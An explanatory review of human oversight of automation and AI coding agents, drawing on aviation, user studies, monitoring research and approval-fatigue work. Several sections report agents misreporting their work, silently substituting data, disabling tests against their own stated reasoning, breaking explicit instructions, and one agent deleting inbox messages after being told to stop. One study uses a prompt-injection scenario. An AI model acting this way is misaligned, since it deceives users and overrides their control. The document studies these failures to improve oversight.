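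A continuous display suits a quantity that changes gradually, such as how much control authority an autopilot has used. It doesn't interrupt operators or sound false alarms, but it works only if they look at it often enough. The control wheel on flight 006 swung most of the way to its limit in about half a minute, so a pilot who checked it every two minutes could have missed the whole movement. Each extra item on the screen also makes the others harder to find, as Belsare's participants discovered when labels and confidence scores covered a crowded table.

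An alert reaches an operator who is looking elsewhere, but its threshold has to separate real trouble from ordinary variation. To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose the hospital robots make 1,000 deliveries a month, and 10 run into trouble that needs a person. An alert could sound when a robot is 2 minutes late or when it is 6 minutes late.

| Alert sounds at | Real problems caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
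|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes late | 9 of 10 | 99 | 8% |
| 6 minutes late | 7 of 10 | 7 | 50% |

With the early alert, the porter would find nothing wrong 11 times out of 12 and might reasonably start to ignore it. The later alert is more believable, but it misses three problems and leaves less time to deal with the rest. The boat's rudder alert has the same trade-off. Even a fairly accurate alert will produce mostly false alarms if real trouble is rare enough.

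Messages about changes of plan are useful when the machine starts doing something different. For example, a 737 can switch by itself from holding its rate of climb to protecting its airspeed. These messages can also arrive before the machine acts, so the operator can object. But they don't report a problem that leaves the plan unchanged. The autopilot on flight 006 was trying to keep the wings level throughout, so a system that reported only changes of plan would have sent nothing while the correction grew.

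The number of these messages rises with the number of machines and how often they replan. Participants in the RoboLeader study took about 8 seconds over each recommendation and received 12 an hour. At that rate, recommendations from ten such convoys would take up 16 minutes of every hour, not counting the time the operator spends checking cameras or answering the radio. Accurate messages can also waste time. If a hospital robot reports every detour around a chair, the porter has to read all its messages to find the one about the broken lift. False alarms cause a similar problem.

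Designers can reduce these problems by reporting different kinds of information on different schedules. An autopilot could show its remaining control authority on a gauge, sound an alert when it is close to its limit or approaching it fast, and send a message only when it changes its goal or method. The alert could include an estimate of how long the autopilot can keep correcting, which is the Level 3 information that matters most at that moment.

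## Do people who delegate work to AI agents lose awareness in the same way?

People can lose track of a machine even when it makes no mistakes. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, had 24 students play a computer game with a software partner programmed to make no errors. Each player moved a figure through nine rooms, collecting coloured blocks and delivering them in a set order. Players could see only the blocks in their current room and couldn't see each other. The partner reported only the tasks it had finished.

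Every student played at four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the student told the partner to do | What the partner chose for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single steps, such as entering a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Short sequences, such as carrying a block to the drop-off area | Nothing |
| 3 | Find or deliver a particular colour | Which rooms to search |
| 4 | Complete the whole task | Everything |

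As autonomy increased, the students gave fewer commands and found the partner less demanding, but they also felt less aware of what it was doing and what it would do next. Johnson and colleagues call this problem opacity, and connect it with the work of Norman and of Woods and Sarter. The partner carried out its own task correctly throughout, but at the highest level of autonomy the pair kept getting in each other's way. They spent more time carrying blocks of the same colour, which wasted one player's effort, and the partner blocked doorways far more often. Five of the ten blocks that players dropped in the corridor or delivered in the wrong order were at this level.

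Completion times did not differ significantly between levels, so these mistakes didn't measurably slow the teams down. The highest level was not the fastest for 83% of the students, but with four levels, chance alone would produce 75%. The design also favoured duplicated work at level 4, because the partner could choose which block to fetch only at that level. Since the partner said almost nothing at any level, the experiment can't separate the effects of autonomy and silence. A partner that announced which colour it was fetching might have avoided much of the duplication.

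### How an AI agent differs from an autopilot

The partner in the game followed a fixed program, whereas an AI agent uses a language model to plan and carry out several steps with tools to reach a goal it was given. Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which read and edit files, run programs and report back to the person who assigned the work. That person is the operator and exercises a form of supervisory control, as the captain of flight 006 did while the autopilot was flying.

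| | Autopilot on flight 006 | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | 67 seconds between the autopilot reaching its limit and the captain disconnecting it | Often hours or days, unless the work takes effect at once |
| Possible actions | Moving the ailerons and spoilers | Almost anything the computer and its permissions allow |
| Intermediate steps | A control wheel turning in front of the pilots | A log that may run to hundreds of entries |
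| Reversibility | The crew could not undo the fall | Usually easy while the work is still a draft |
| How failure appears | The aircraft rolls | The result may look like a success |

The best record of how people use these agents is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to make their logs public. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, half of the agent's turns lasted no more than about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or longer. Unlike the captain, a programmer who comes back after an hour can usually read the work before using it, and a mistake in a draft doesn't get worse in the meantime. The pressure comes more from deadlines and the amount there is to read.

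Remedies from aviation are harder to apply to coding agents because the agents take such a wide range of actions. More than 45% of their tool calls were operating system commands, which can do anything from listing files to contacting another computer. In 48% of Claude Code sessions, the agent handed at least one task to a second agent. An alert on flight 006 would have needed to monitor only the angle of the control wheel, but a coding agent has no comparable single measure of how much of its control authority it is using.

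The logs average about nine tool calls per user message. They show what the agent did at each step, but in Woods and Sarter's terms, this makes the data available, not observable. A pilot can see the autopilot's whole correction at that moment by glancing at the control wheel, whereas a programmer might have to read dozens of log entries to find the one that matters.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work in about half of their messages. The second figure is approximate because a language model classified the objections, and in a test of 100 messages it agreed with human judges 79% of the time on whether a message was an objection. Still, these users were doing more than watching. Their objections show that they noticed some problems, but not how many they missed.

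Most of the problems that users notice are easy to fix. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions in which a user corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 90.5% of them, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% involved easily reversed damage, and 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as the loss of unsaved work. A language model assigned these severity ratings, which matched the experts' ratings in only 64% of a sample.

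Tang and colleagues warn that their findings don't show the agents are safe, because people were there to stop them. When users worked with an agent inside a code editor, 1.6% of the damaging episodes affected something outside the project. The figure was 7.8% for agents run from a command line, and people tend to give those agents broader tasks. When an agent sends an email or deletes a customer's records, that action is as irreversible as many machine actions.

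The most important difference may be how failures become visible. On flight 006, the aircraft's roll eventually showed that something was wrong. A program that mishandles refunds can produce a plausible total every month until someone compares it with the bank statement. The programmer may not discover the error until long after forgetting the task, and may never discover it at all.

### Working around an obstacle and making an error

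Suppose a club secretary asks an agent to add up the year's membership income. The agent's login for the payments database has expired, so it uses a copy of the data saved in March and returns a total without mentioning this. This workaround resembles the autopilot's silent compensation because the agent got past an obstacle and delivered a result that looked normal.

Now suppose the login works, but the agent writes a formula that ignores refunds. The total is too high, but the agent met no obstacle to report, so the error is silent.

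The agent's log of the workaround would contain the failed login and the switch to the March copy, so the agent could have told the secretary about both. For the error, the log contains the formula but nothing marking it as wrong. A fuller account of the agent's steps would help only if the secretary read the formula and spotted the problem. A test would be more reliable, such as entering a £50 payment and a £50 refund and checking that the total is zero.

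An agent's workaround can also produce a wrong result. While the autopilot had enough control authority, it kept the wings level, as the crew wanted. The agent's workaround changed the answer, because it gave income up to March instead of income for the year. If the copy had been fully up to date, the total would have been correct, but the secretary still would not have known that the login had expired, and next month's total could have been wrong for that reason. That case would be closer to flight 006, where a correct result also hid a growing problem.

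Some actions belong to both categories. If an agent's code fails a test and the agent disables the test, it has both worked around an obstacle and hidden an error.

### An experiment with planted defects

Errors are easier to study than workarounds because researchers can plant them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a study of 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming. Participants used a coding agent to write six short functions for tasks such as handling class timetables and members' bills. The agent put its code directly into the file, and participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples, or ask the agent about it.

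They also had to run a set of automatic checks, and could move on only when the code passed. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functionality. Each participant worked under three conditions, with two tasks in each:

- The agent's code was correct and passed the checks.
- The code contained a silent defect, an error that the visible checks did not reveal, so it passed.
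- The code contained an obvious defect and failed the checks, with a comment pointing out the problem.

The tasks came in two rounds of three, with one task from each condition in each round. Participants saw their results for the first round before starting the second.

One participant did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 tasks with usable results. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%. Their success varied greatly from task to task.

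| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show the current state of gym machines | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps the first request in the file instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
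| Merge duplicate labels | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants' confidence in their solutions was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. Of the 43 failed tasks with a valid confidence rating, 34 (79%) were rated 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their first-round results did little to change this. In the second round, participants' average confidence was 3.94 when they missed the defect and 4.22 when they resolved it.

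Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. Those who found a defect also had to fix it and test the code again, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes of checking would have uncovered the missed defects. Participants rated their own thoroughness at an average of 4.14 out of 5 for resolved tasks and 3.49 for unresolved ones, but they gave these ratings after the task, when anyone who had found a defect had good reason to feel thorough.

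### Where the checking broke down

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the compulsory checks on the agent's work. Dissanayake and colleagues used the participants' messages, test code and logged actions to trace how far this checking went.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Any additional checking | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
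| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants resolved the other two of the 28 defects without going through all these stages. In 23 tasks, the extra checks stayed generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. Such checks would probably miss the defect in the billing task, and so would a reasonable test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

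In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant, which looks like a failure of comprehension in Endsley's terms. More often, they never produced the evidence. The control wheel on flight 006 turned whether or not the captain looked at it, but a programmer checking an agent's code may have to think of the right test before there is anything to see. A better view of the agent's steps would not necessarily solve this.

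Participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do additional checking, but they aimed their checks better and recognised the defect more often. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of this improvement. One participant who had failed a task in the first round thought afterwards that "there might be a trap in the questions". People who use agents at work seldom get a list of the errors they missed.

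Skill in Python also mattered. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's argument that supervising a machine takes the same skills as doing the work by hand. In interviews before the experiment, one person said that their coding skills were getting rusty because they generated everything with AI.

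### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Another person in the same interviews said an AI system's reference to a non-existent article had "snapped me out of it". Dissanayake and colleagues therefore examined whether participants checked more carefully after the agent visibly failed.

Participants resolved silent defects at about the same rate whether the silent-defect task came before the visible failure in a round (39%) or after it (40%). This comparison is weak because each participant did the three conditions in the same order in both rounds, so the second-round tasks in the "before" group still came after a visible failure in the first round.

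Within the "after" group, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task came directly after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. This suggests that a single success might be enough to make people relax again, which would fit the complacency account.

But the 9.1% success rate is only one resolved defect in 11 attempts. Six people did two tasks each, and one result is missing. One more resolved defect would have doubled the rate to 18%. The attempts are also not independent, because a person who checks carelessly once may well do so again. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from less than 1% to about 41%, which includes the 39% average for the whole experiment.

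That missing success may exist, because 40 percent of the 35 tasks in the "after" group is 14, but the two smaller groups together contain only 13 resolved defects. The paper does not explain the difference.

The order of the tasks is another possible explanation. For these six people, the silent defect always came last in the round, and some defects were much harder to find than others. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but with so few people, no adjustment can fully separate the two explanations. The researchers call the result suggestive and say larger studies should vary the timing of the failure independently.

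### Missing a defect is not the same as losing awareness

The experiment measured whether participants resolved defects, not their situation awareness. The researchers didn't stop the task, as they could have with a method like SAGAT, to ask what the code did, what it had been tested on or how it would handle an unusual case. A participant could understand the code perfectly but fail by misreading the requirements, or barely understand it and succeed by happening to choose the right test.

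The study also had no group that wrote the functions by hand. People make mistakes like these in their own code too, and a single wrong symbol is enough to merge back-to-back classes. So we can't tell from the 39% success rate whether delegating the work made participants less likely to notice a defect. Endsley and Kiris could draw a conclusion about automation because some of their participants had made the decisions themselves.

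The tasks also gave participants little time to lose track of what the agent was doing. The agent produced one short function at a time, so participants judged finished work and did not have to follow a long series of actions. They encountered defects in two-thirds of the tasks, which should have made them suspicious. However, one participant admitted putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

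Passing checks can also give false reassurance in real software projects. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of tasks from such projects. The agent's work passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of cases. When METR reviewed a subset of the work by hand, none of it was ready to use without changes. Much more capable models have come out since, so these figures don't describe current agents, but they show how large the gap between passing tests and finished work can be.

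### What agents did and what they reported

People who delegate a long task to an agent may read only its report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from SWE-chat sessions with the logs of the work they described. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported, and 57 of those reports contained three or more such claims.

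Yang and colleagues separately analysed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69%, the agent had overstated what the work achieved, though it had often done real work. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to the wrong place, so the proposal the user wanted to update was unchanged. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the old version and the new one had not started.

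Much like the participants who relied on a passing check, these users had a real sign of success that didn't establish what they wanted to know. Correcting the problem took a median of three further messages from the user and under six minutes of recorded work by the agent. That is minor compared with an aircraft accident, but these figures cover only the cases in which the user noticed something wrong.

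The 37% includes unsupported claims as well as false ones, and even minor slips such as a wrong count, so it should not be read as the rate of serious deception. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 post by the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work, and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. The two figures are compatible because the 37% is the share of reports with any unfaithful claim, while the 2% is the share of sessions with a severe one.

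Tang and colleagues found that agents misreported their work in 23% of the episodes in which users objected to it. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of problems per user message fell. The share could have grown because other problems declined faster, so the increase doesn't show that agents misreported their work more often. It was not statistically significant when the researchers looked at code editors and command-line agents separately.

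These studies provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because all of them draw at least partly on SWE-chat. Yang and colleagues also took their admitted claims from cases that Tang and colleagues had identified. The programmers in SWE-chat chose to publish their logs, and the collection tends to leave out sessions where the user abandoned all of the agent's work. It therefore provides little evidence about private company projects, and even less about agents that book travel or handle accounts.

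Agents may also misreport more when the work is hard to check. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher describes agents overselling their results. He thinks the problem is more common in his work because he often gives them difficult tasks that are not easy to verify. This is one person's impression, but operators most need accurate reports on tasks like these.

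None of these studies measured how often agents work around an obstacle without reporting it. Yang and colleagues checked the claims in the reports, so a report could pass even if it left out a workaround. In the club secretary example, "I added up the payments in the file" would be true. Tang and colleagues could find a workaround only if the user had noticed it and objected.

Indirect evidence suggests that agents sometimes work around obstacles without reporting it. In 28% of the episodes in which an agent reported inaccurately on its own work, it had also broken an explicit instruction, typically by reporting that it had met a condition when it had not. Transluce describes agents that wrote in their reasoning that they shouldn't disable tests, then disabled them without telling the user. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to start from the obstacles in the logs,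 such as failed logins, missing files and failing tests, and check whether the agent told the user what it did about each one.

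## What should an AI agent report about the work it was given?

Norman thought automation lacked the intelligence to comment on its work as a good first officer would. An AI agent can write that a database isn't responding and answer questions about what it did next. Designers now have to decide what the agent should report from possibly hundreds of steps. They also have to make its account accurate, and short enough that someone will read it.

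### Three reports on one piece of work

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to add August's figures to the monthly sales report. The agent can't reach the sales database, so it finds a file of July's figures, copies them into the August column and redraws the charts. It could then send the manager any of these messages.

| Type of message | Content |
|---|---|
| Result only | "The sales report is up to date. August sales were £412,000." |
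| Full action log | 64 entries. Entry 17 records a failed connection to the database, and entry 21 records that the agent opened the July file. Most of the others concern charts and formatting. |
| Exception report | "August's figures are missing. I couldn't connect to the database, so the August column contains July's figures. The August total and growth rate are wrong. See log entries 17 and 21." |

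The result-only message gives the manager no reason to look further unless they notice that July and August are identical. The log contains the relevant facts, but the manager would have to find two entries and connect them. Neither entry looks alarming by itself, since an agent might open July's file just to compare the two months. The exception report connects them by describing the substitution, its effect and the evidence. In the transparency model's terms, it covers what the agent did and what follows from it, with only a brief reason.

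Reporting the substitution doesn't make it a good decision. The wrong figures are still in the report, and someone could forward it without the message. Leaving the August column empty would have been safer.

An exception report also has to leave out routine details, such as a retried download or new colours for a chart. A reasonable rule is to report a choice if knowing about it would change what the manager does.

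### Does it help to put the consequence first?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested messages similar to these three, although its participants were approving actions in advance. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks for permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, so only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

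Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which would have broken the user's instructions. The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different amount of information. One group saw the user's original instructions and a full log in time order. Another saw the same facts organised around the consequence, with a statement that the agent was about to send the auditor an attachment that came from raw invoice rows, and links to the log entries that supported this.

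| Information shown | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Description with exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

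Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence at all. Organising it by consequence may have helped further, but the support for this is weak. After statistical adjustment, people shown the evidence this way approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests than people shown the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They also decided about five seconds faster. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests, so a single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

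Even the best group approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests. Half the requests in the experiment were forbidden, but such requests would be much rarer at work. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are forbidden and that people approve them at the same rates as in the study. With the short description, they would approve five or six forbidden requests and refuse about 80 permitted ones. With the consequence display, they would approve two or three forbidden requests but refuse about 140 permitted ones and spend nearly five more hours deciding. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a forbidden request would do. The difference in how many permitted requests people refused could be due to chance, since it comes from 7 decisions out of 120.

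A better-organised account can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when an agent's steps appeared as a list or a summary. Users were more confident with a redesigned display, especially when they were wrong. One possible cause was the prominent green checkmarks beside requirements, some of which the system had wrongly confirmed. Hossain's consequence statement gave no verdict, and participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with it than with the log. The displays differed in other ways too, but a statement about July's figures gives people a specific claim to verify, while a checkmark encourages them to accept the system's judgment.

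### Finding the decisions worth reporting

Someone or something has to pick entries 17 and 21 out of the sales agent's log. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, give this job to a second language model, which they call a monitor. To make the log easier for the monitor to use, an ordinary program first reorganises it into what they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. With the sales report, the method would work as follows:

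1. The program splits the log into pieces of evidence. Each paragraph that the agent wrote is one piece, and so is each tool call together with its result. Every piece keeps its original wording and position.
2. It groups the pieces into behaviours, each made up of a request, the agent's actions and the agent's response. Here, the request for August's figures would appear with the failed connection, the July file and the claim that the report is up to date.
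3. It groups behaviours that belong to the same task and links related tasks, such as one that refers back to another.
4. It lays out the tasks with their evidence and marks which one is current.
5. The monitor reads the result and names the decision that most needs the user's attention, along with its effect and one or two pieces of evidence.

The method can also examine a finished program. It groups the conditions, operations and results in the code and shows the monitor the parts that match the written requirements.

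Sun and colleagues built three tests for a monitor, with 100 examples each. In the first, they deleted 484 requirements from project documents, and the monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the documents no longer mentioned. In the second, they planted 500 changes that altered documented behaviour but still passed the project's tests. The third used real coding-agent sessions from SWE-chat, cut off just before the user objected to something, and the monitor had to identify the decision that prompted the objection.

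Eight language models served as monitors, working from either the original material or the graph. In the two tests on finished code, they also used RepoGraph, an existing method for mapping code. The scores below are averages over the eight models, calculated from the published results. They range from 0 to 1 and measure how well the monitors located the right evidence.

| Test | Original material | RepoGraph | Behavior graph |
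|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted requirements | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Planted changes | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Real sessions | 0.51 | Not tested | 0.56 |

The gain was smallest on the real sessions, which are the closest to the sales report. All eight models improved there, citing at least one correct piece of evidence in 3 to 12 more sessions out of 100, but even the best models did so in only 61 out of 100. Three models did worse on long sessions than on short ones when working from the original log, and using the graph made up part of the difference.

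Sun and colleagues also measured false alarms for three models, because a monitor could catch every decision worth reporting by flagging everything. They used 50 real sessions that contained such a decision and 50 that didn't.

| Monitor | Sessions correctly flagged, log → graph | Sessions needlessly flagged, log → graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% → 94% | 88% → 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% → 58% | 40% → 30% |
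| GLM-5.3 | 46% → 54% | 36% → 16% |

The graph helped in every case, but these rates would still be a problem in daily use. If one session in ten contained a decision worth reporting, only about 27% of GLM-5.3's alerts and about 11% of GPT-5.6 Luna's would be real, even with the graph.

Better organisation of the log can't solve all of this. When the researchers examined the real sessions in which these three monitors had failed, they found that the monitor had the right evidence every time but misjudged its importance. Importance is also partly a matter of opinion. For this test, a model drafted labels marking decisions as either ones the user must know about or ones merely worth knowing about, and human reviewers changed a quarter of the labels.

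No users took part in these tests, so the tests can't show whether people would make better decisions with the monitor's help. In the real sessions, the researchers identified important decisions from users' objections, so they would have missed a substitution that nobody noticed, like the one in the sales report.

Sun and colleagues also gave the agent Codex five research tasks, once normally and once with a review process that used the graph. One task required a live check of an outside service. In the normal run, the checks passed only because the software had returned a stored response, but the agent reported that verification had succeeded. With the review process, the agent found that it had made no live requests and reported that the connection remained unverified. The review process also did better in the other four cases. However, it included checklists and an instruction to inspect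 evidence before finishing, and each task was run only once each way, so the cases can't show how much of the benefit came from the graph.

### Approval fatigue

A person still has to judge whatever an agent or a monitor reports. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agent designs make people worse at this job. Developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance, so someone has to supervise the agent while it works. That person is usually also trying to get their own work done, and the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. After granting one permission request after another, users stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

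They connect this with Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they don't practise. They add that, unlike with autopilots, developers may treat approvals as signs of success when they train or evaluate later agents. A tired person tends to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training could produce more of these summaries and make later approvals even less careful.

Some steps of the argument have better support than others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information, while 30.8% reviewed its changes step by step. These results support the point about workload. As evidence of a lasting loss of ability, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other forms of automation and AI use, people's own accounts,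 and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task very different from supervising an agent. They describe the feedback loop through training as potential and don't measure it.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and other errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance. One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

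| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of approval requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group that had to approve everything blocked the most, though it should have done worst if every extra request made people less careful. Eighteen requests in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a programmer who has answered such requests for months. But it does show that cutting the number of requests isn't enough to make people more careful with those that remain.

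The standing rules failed mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected already, but the experiment didn't test this. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the standing-rules group, so the groups were not fully randomised. Approving an unrequested action was not always a mistake. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action themselves, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

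### Proposed remedies and objections

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design with the reviewer's attention in mind and employers to protect the reviewer's skills. Their paper collects remedies without testing them, so evidence for each has to come from other sources.

| Measure | Purpose | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's | Keeps the agent's answer from steering theirs | Research on AI advice |
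| Agents need explicit verification before consequential steps | Saves attention for decisions that matter | Yan tested approval requests, and people still allowed many unrequested actions |
| Employers plant known errors in the agent's work | Reveals when reviewers have stopped checking | A proposal for agents, based on a technique from other settings |
| Software tracks whether reviewers ask for more evidence when stakes rise | Detects fading attention | A new proposal |
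| Employers schedule breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI | Limits fatigue and loss of skill | Research on fatigue and automation |
| Auditors compare the agent's summary with its log | Catches false accounts | Yang and colleagues found many false or unsupported claims this way |

Some of these have drawbacks. Tracking how people review is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use the data to judge their performance. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

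One of the three objections they discuss is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions within a plan that is already running. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study the effects. The tasks do differ, but people may still adapt, and nobody has followed agent users for long enough to settle the question.

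Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that explanations help only someone alert enough to examine them, and that no interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't understand the work. Hossain's results partly support both sides. Better evidence cut forbidden approvals by more than half compared with a short description, but many remained.

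The last objection is that well-aligned agents won't need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on human approval can't remove the need for careful reviewers if the approvals come from careless ones. They would use approvals for training only after checking them against an independent measure of oversight quality.

### Approval, notice or report

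An agent can ask for approval before it acts, send a notice while it continues working, or report when it has finished. The choice depends on whether anyone can undo the action, how much harm it could do, and how much an interruption would disrupt the operator's work.

| | Approval before acting | Notice during the work | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Hard or impossible to undo | Possible to undo, but costlier with each step | Easy to undo |
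| Stakes | High | Moderate, mostly wasted work | Low until someone uses the result |
| Interruption | The agent waits for a decision | A brief look, and the agent continues | None until the end |
| Main weakness | Habitual approval | The person may miss it | The harm may already have happened |
| Sales report | Before emailing it to investors | When the database connection fails | After saving a draft |

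The same failed connection can therefore need different treatment depending on what the agent will do next. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes a similar scheme, with logs and later checks for low-risk steps, and a preview or approval for high-impact ones such as payments and deletions. It also recommends that agents use drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where possible. An action that someone can undo no longer needs approval in advance.

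For long tasks with reversible steps, designers can treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem, as Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) do in *When Should Users Check?* A simplified version of the trade-off, which leaves out much of their model, gives the expected time spent on checks and repairs as

(n / k) · c + n · p · s · (k + 1) / 2

Here n is the number of steps, k is the number of steps between checks, c is the time each check takes, p is the chance of an error at each step, and s is the time to redo a step. The formula assumes that an error spoils every later step until the next check. Take a 30-step task in which a check takes 10 seconds, redoing a step takes 20 seconds, and the agent makes an error in 2% of steps.

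| When the person checks | Time on checks | Expected time redoing work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 300 s | 12 s | 312 s |
| After every 6 steps | 50 s | 42 s | 92 s |
| Only at the end | 10 s | 186 s | 196 s |

The best interval between checks is about √(2c / (p · s)), or 7 steps here. If the agent made a tenth as many errors, the best interval would be about 22 steps. So it makes sense to check better agents less often, though that also gives the person less practice, as Bainbridge warned.

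In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 48 people monitored agents and fixed their mistakes, both with intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. This supports the batch reviews that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, at least for saving time. The experiment didn't test notices that let the agent continue, so it can't show whether they would have worked as well.

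The formula also assumes that people notice every error when they check, but even a well-timed check can miss an error if it lacks the right evidence. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants often tested the code in ways that didn't produce the evidence needed to expose a silent defect. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they could correct them.

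People can also settle some questions before the work starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers restrict an agent's settings and draft plans with it, as well as watching it work and reviewing the result. The sales manager could have told the agent to stop if it couldn't reach the database. But this works only if the agent follows the instruction. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. The software that carries out the agent's commands has to enforce limits on actions like these.

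### Checking the report against the record

A clear exception report can still be wrong. The sales agent might write that it used July's figures because August's weren't available yet. The manager would then wait for August's figures, when the actual problem was an expired password. Yang and colleagues found that coding agents' reports often contain false or unsupported claims. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results, making up files or, as in the sales example, replacing sources they couldn't reach.

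The facts in a report should therefore come from a record that the agent can't edit. Hossain and colleagues designed their display with a separate recorder that captures the agent's commands and their effects, but not the agent's description of them. For the sales report, a program could list each failed connection and the name and date of every file the agent used. The agent could still explain what happened, but the program would flag any July file used for August figures, even if the agent didn't mention it.

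An independent check would also make a report with no exceptions more informative. If the manager has only the agent's report, the absence of a warning could mean that nothing went wrong or that the agent left something out. With the check, the manager at least knows that the program looked for failed connections and outdated files and found none.

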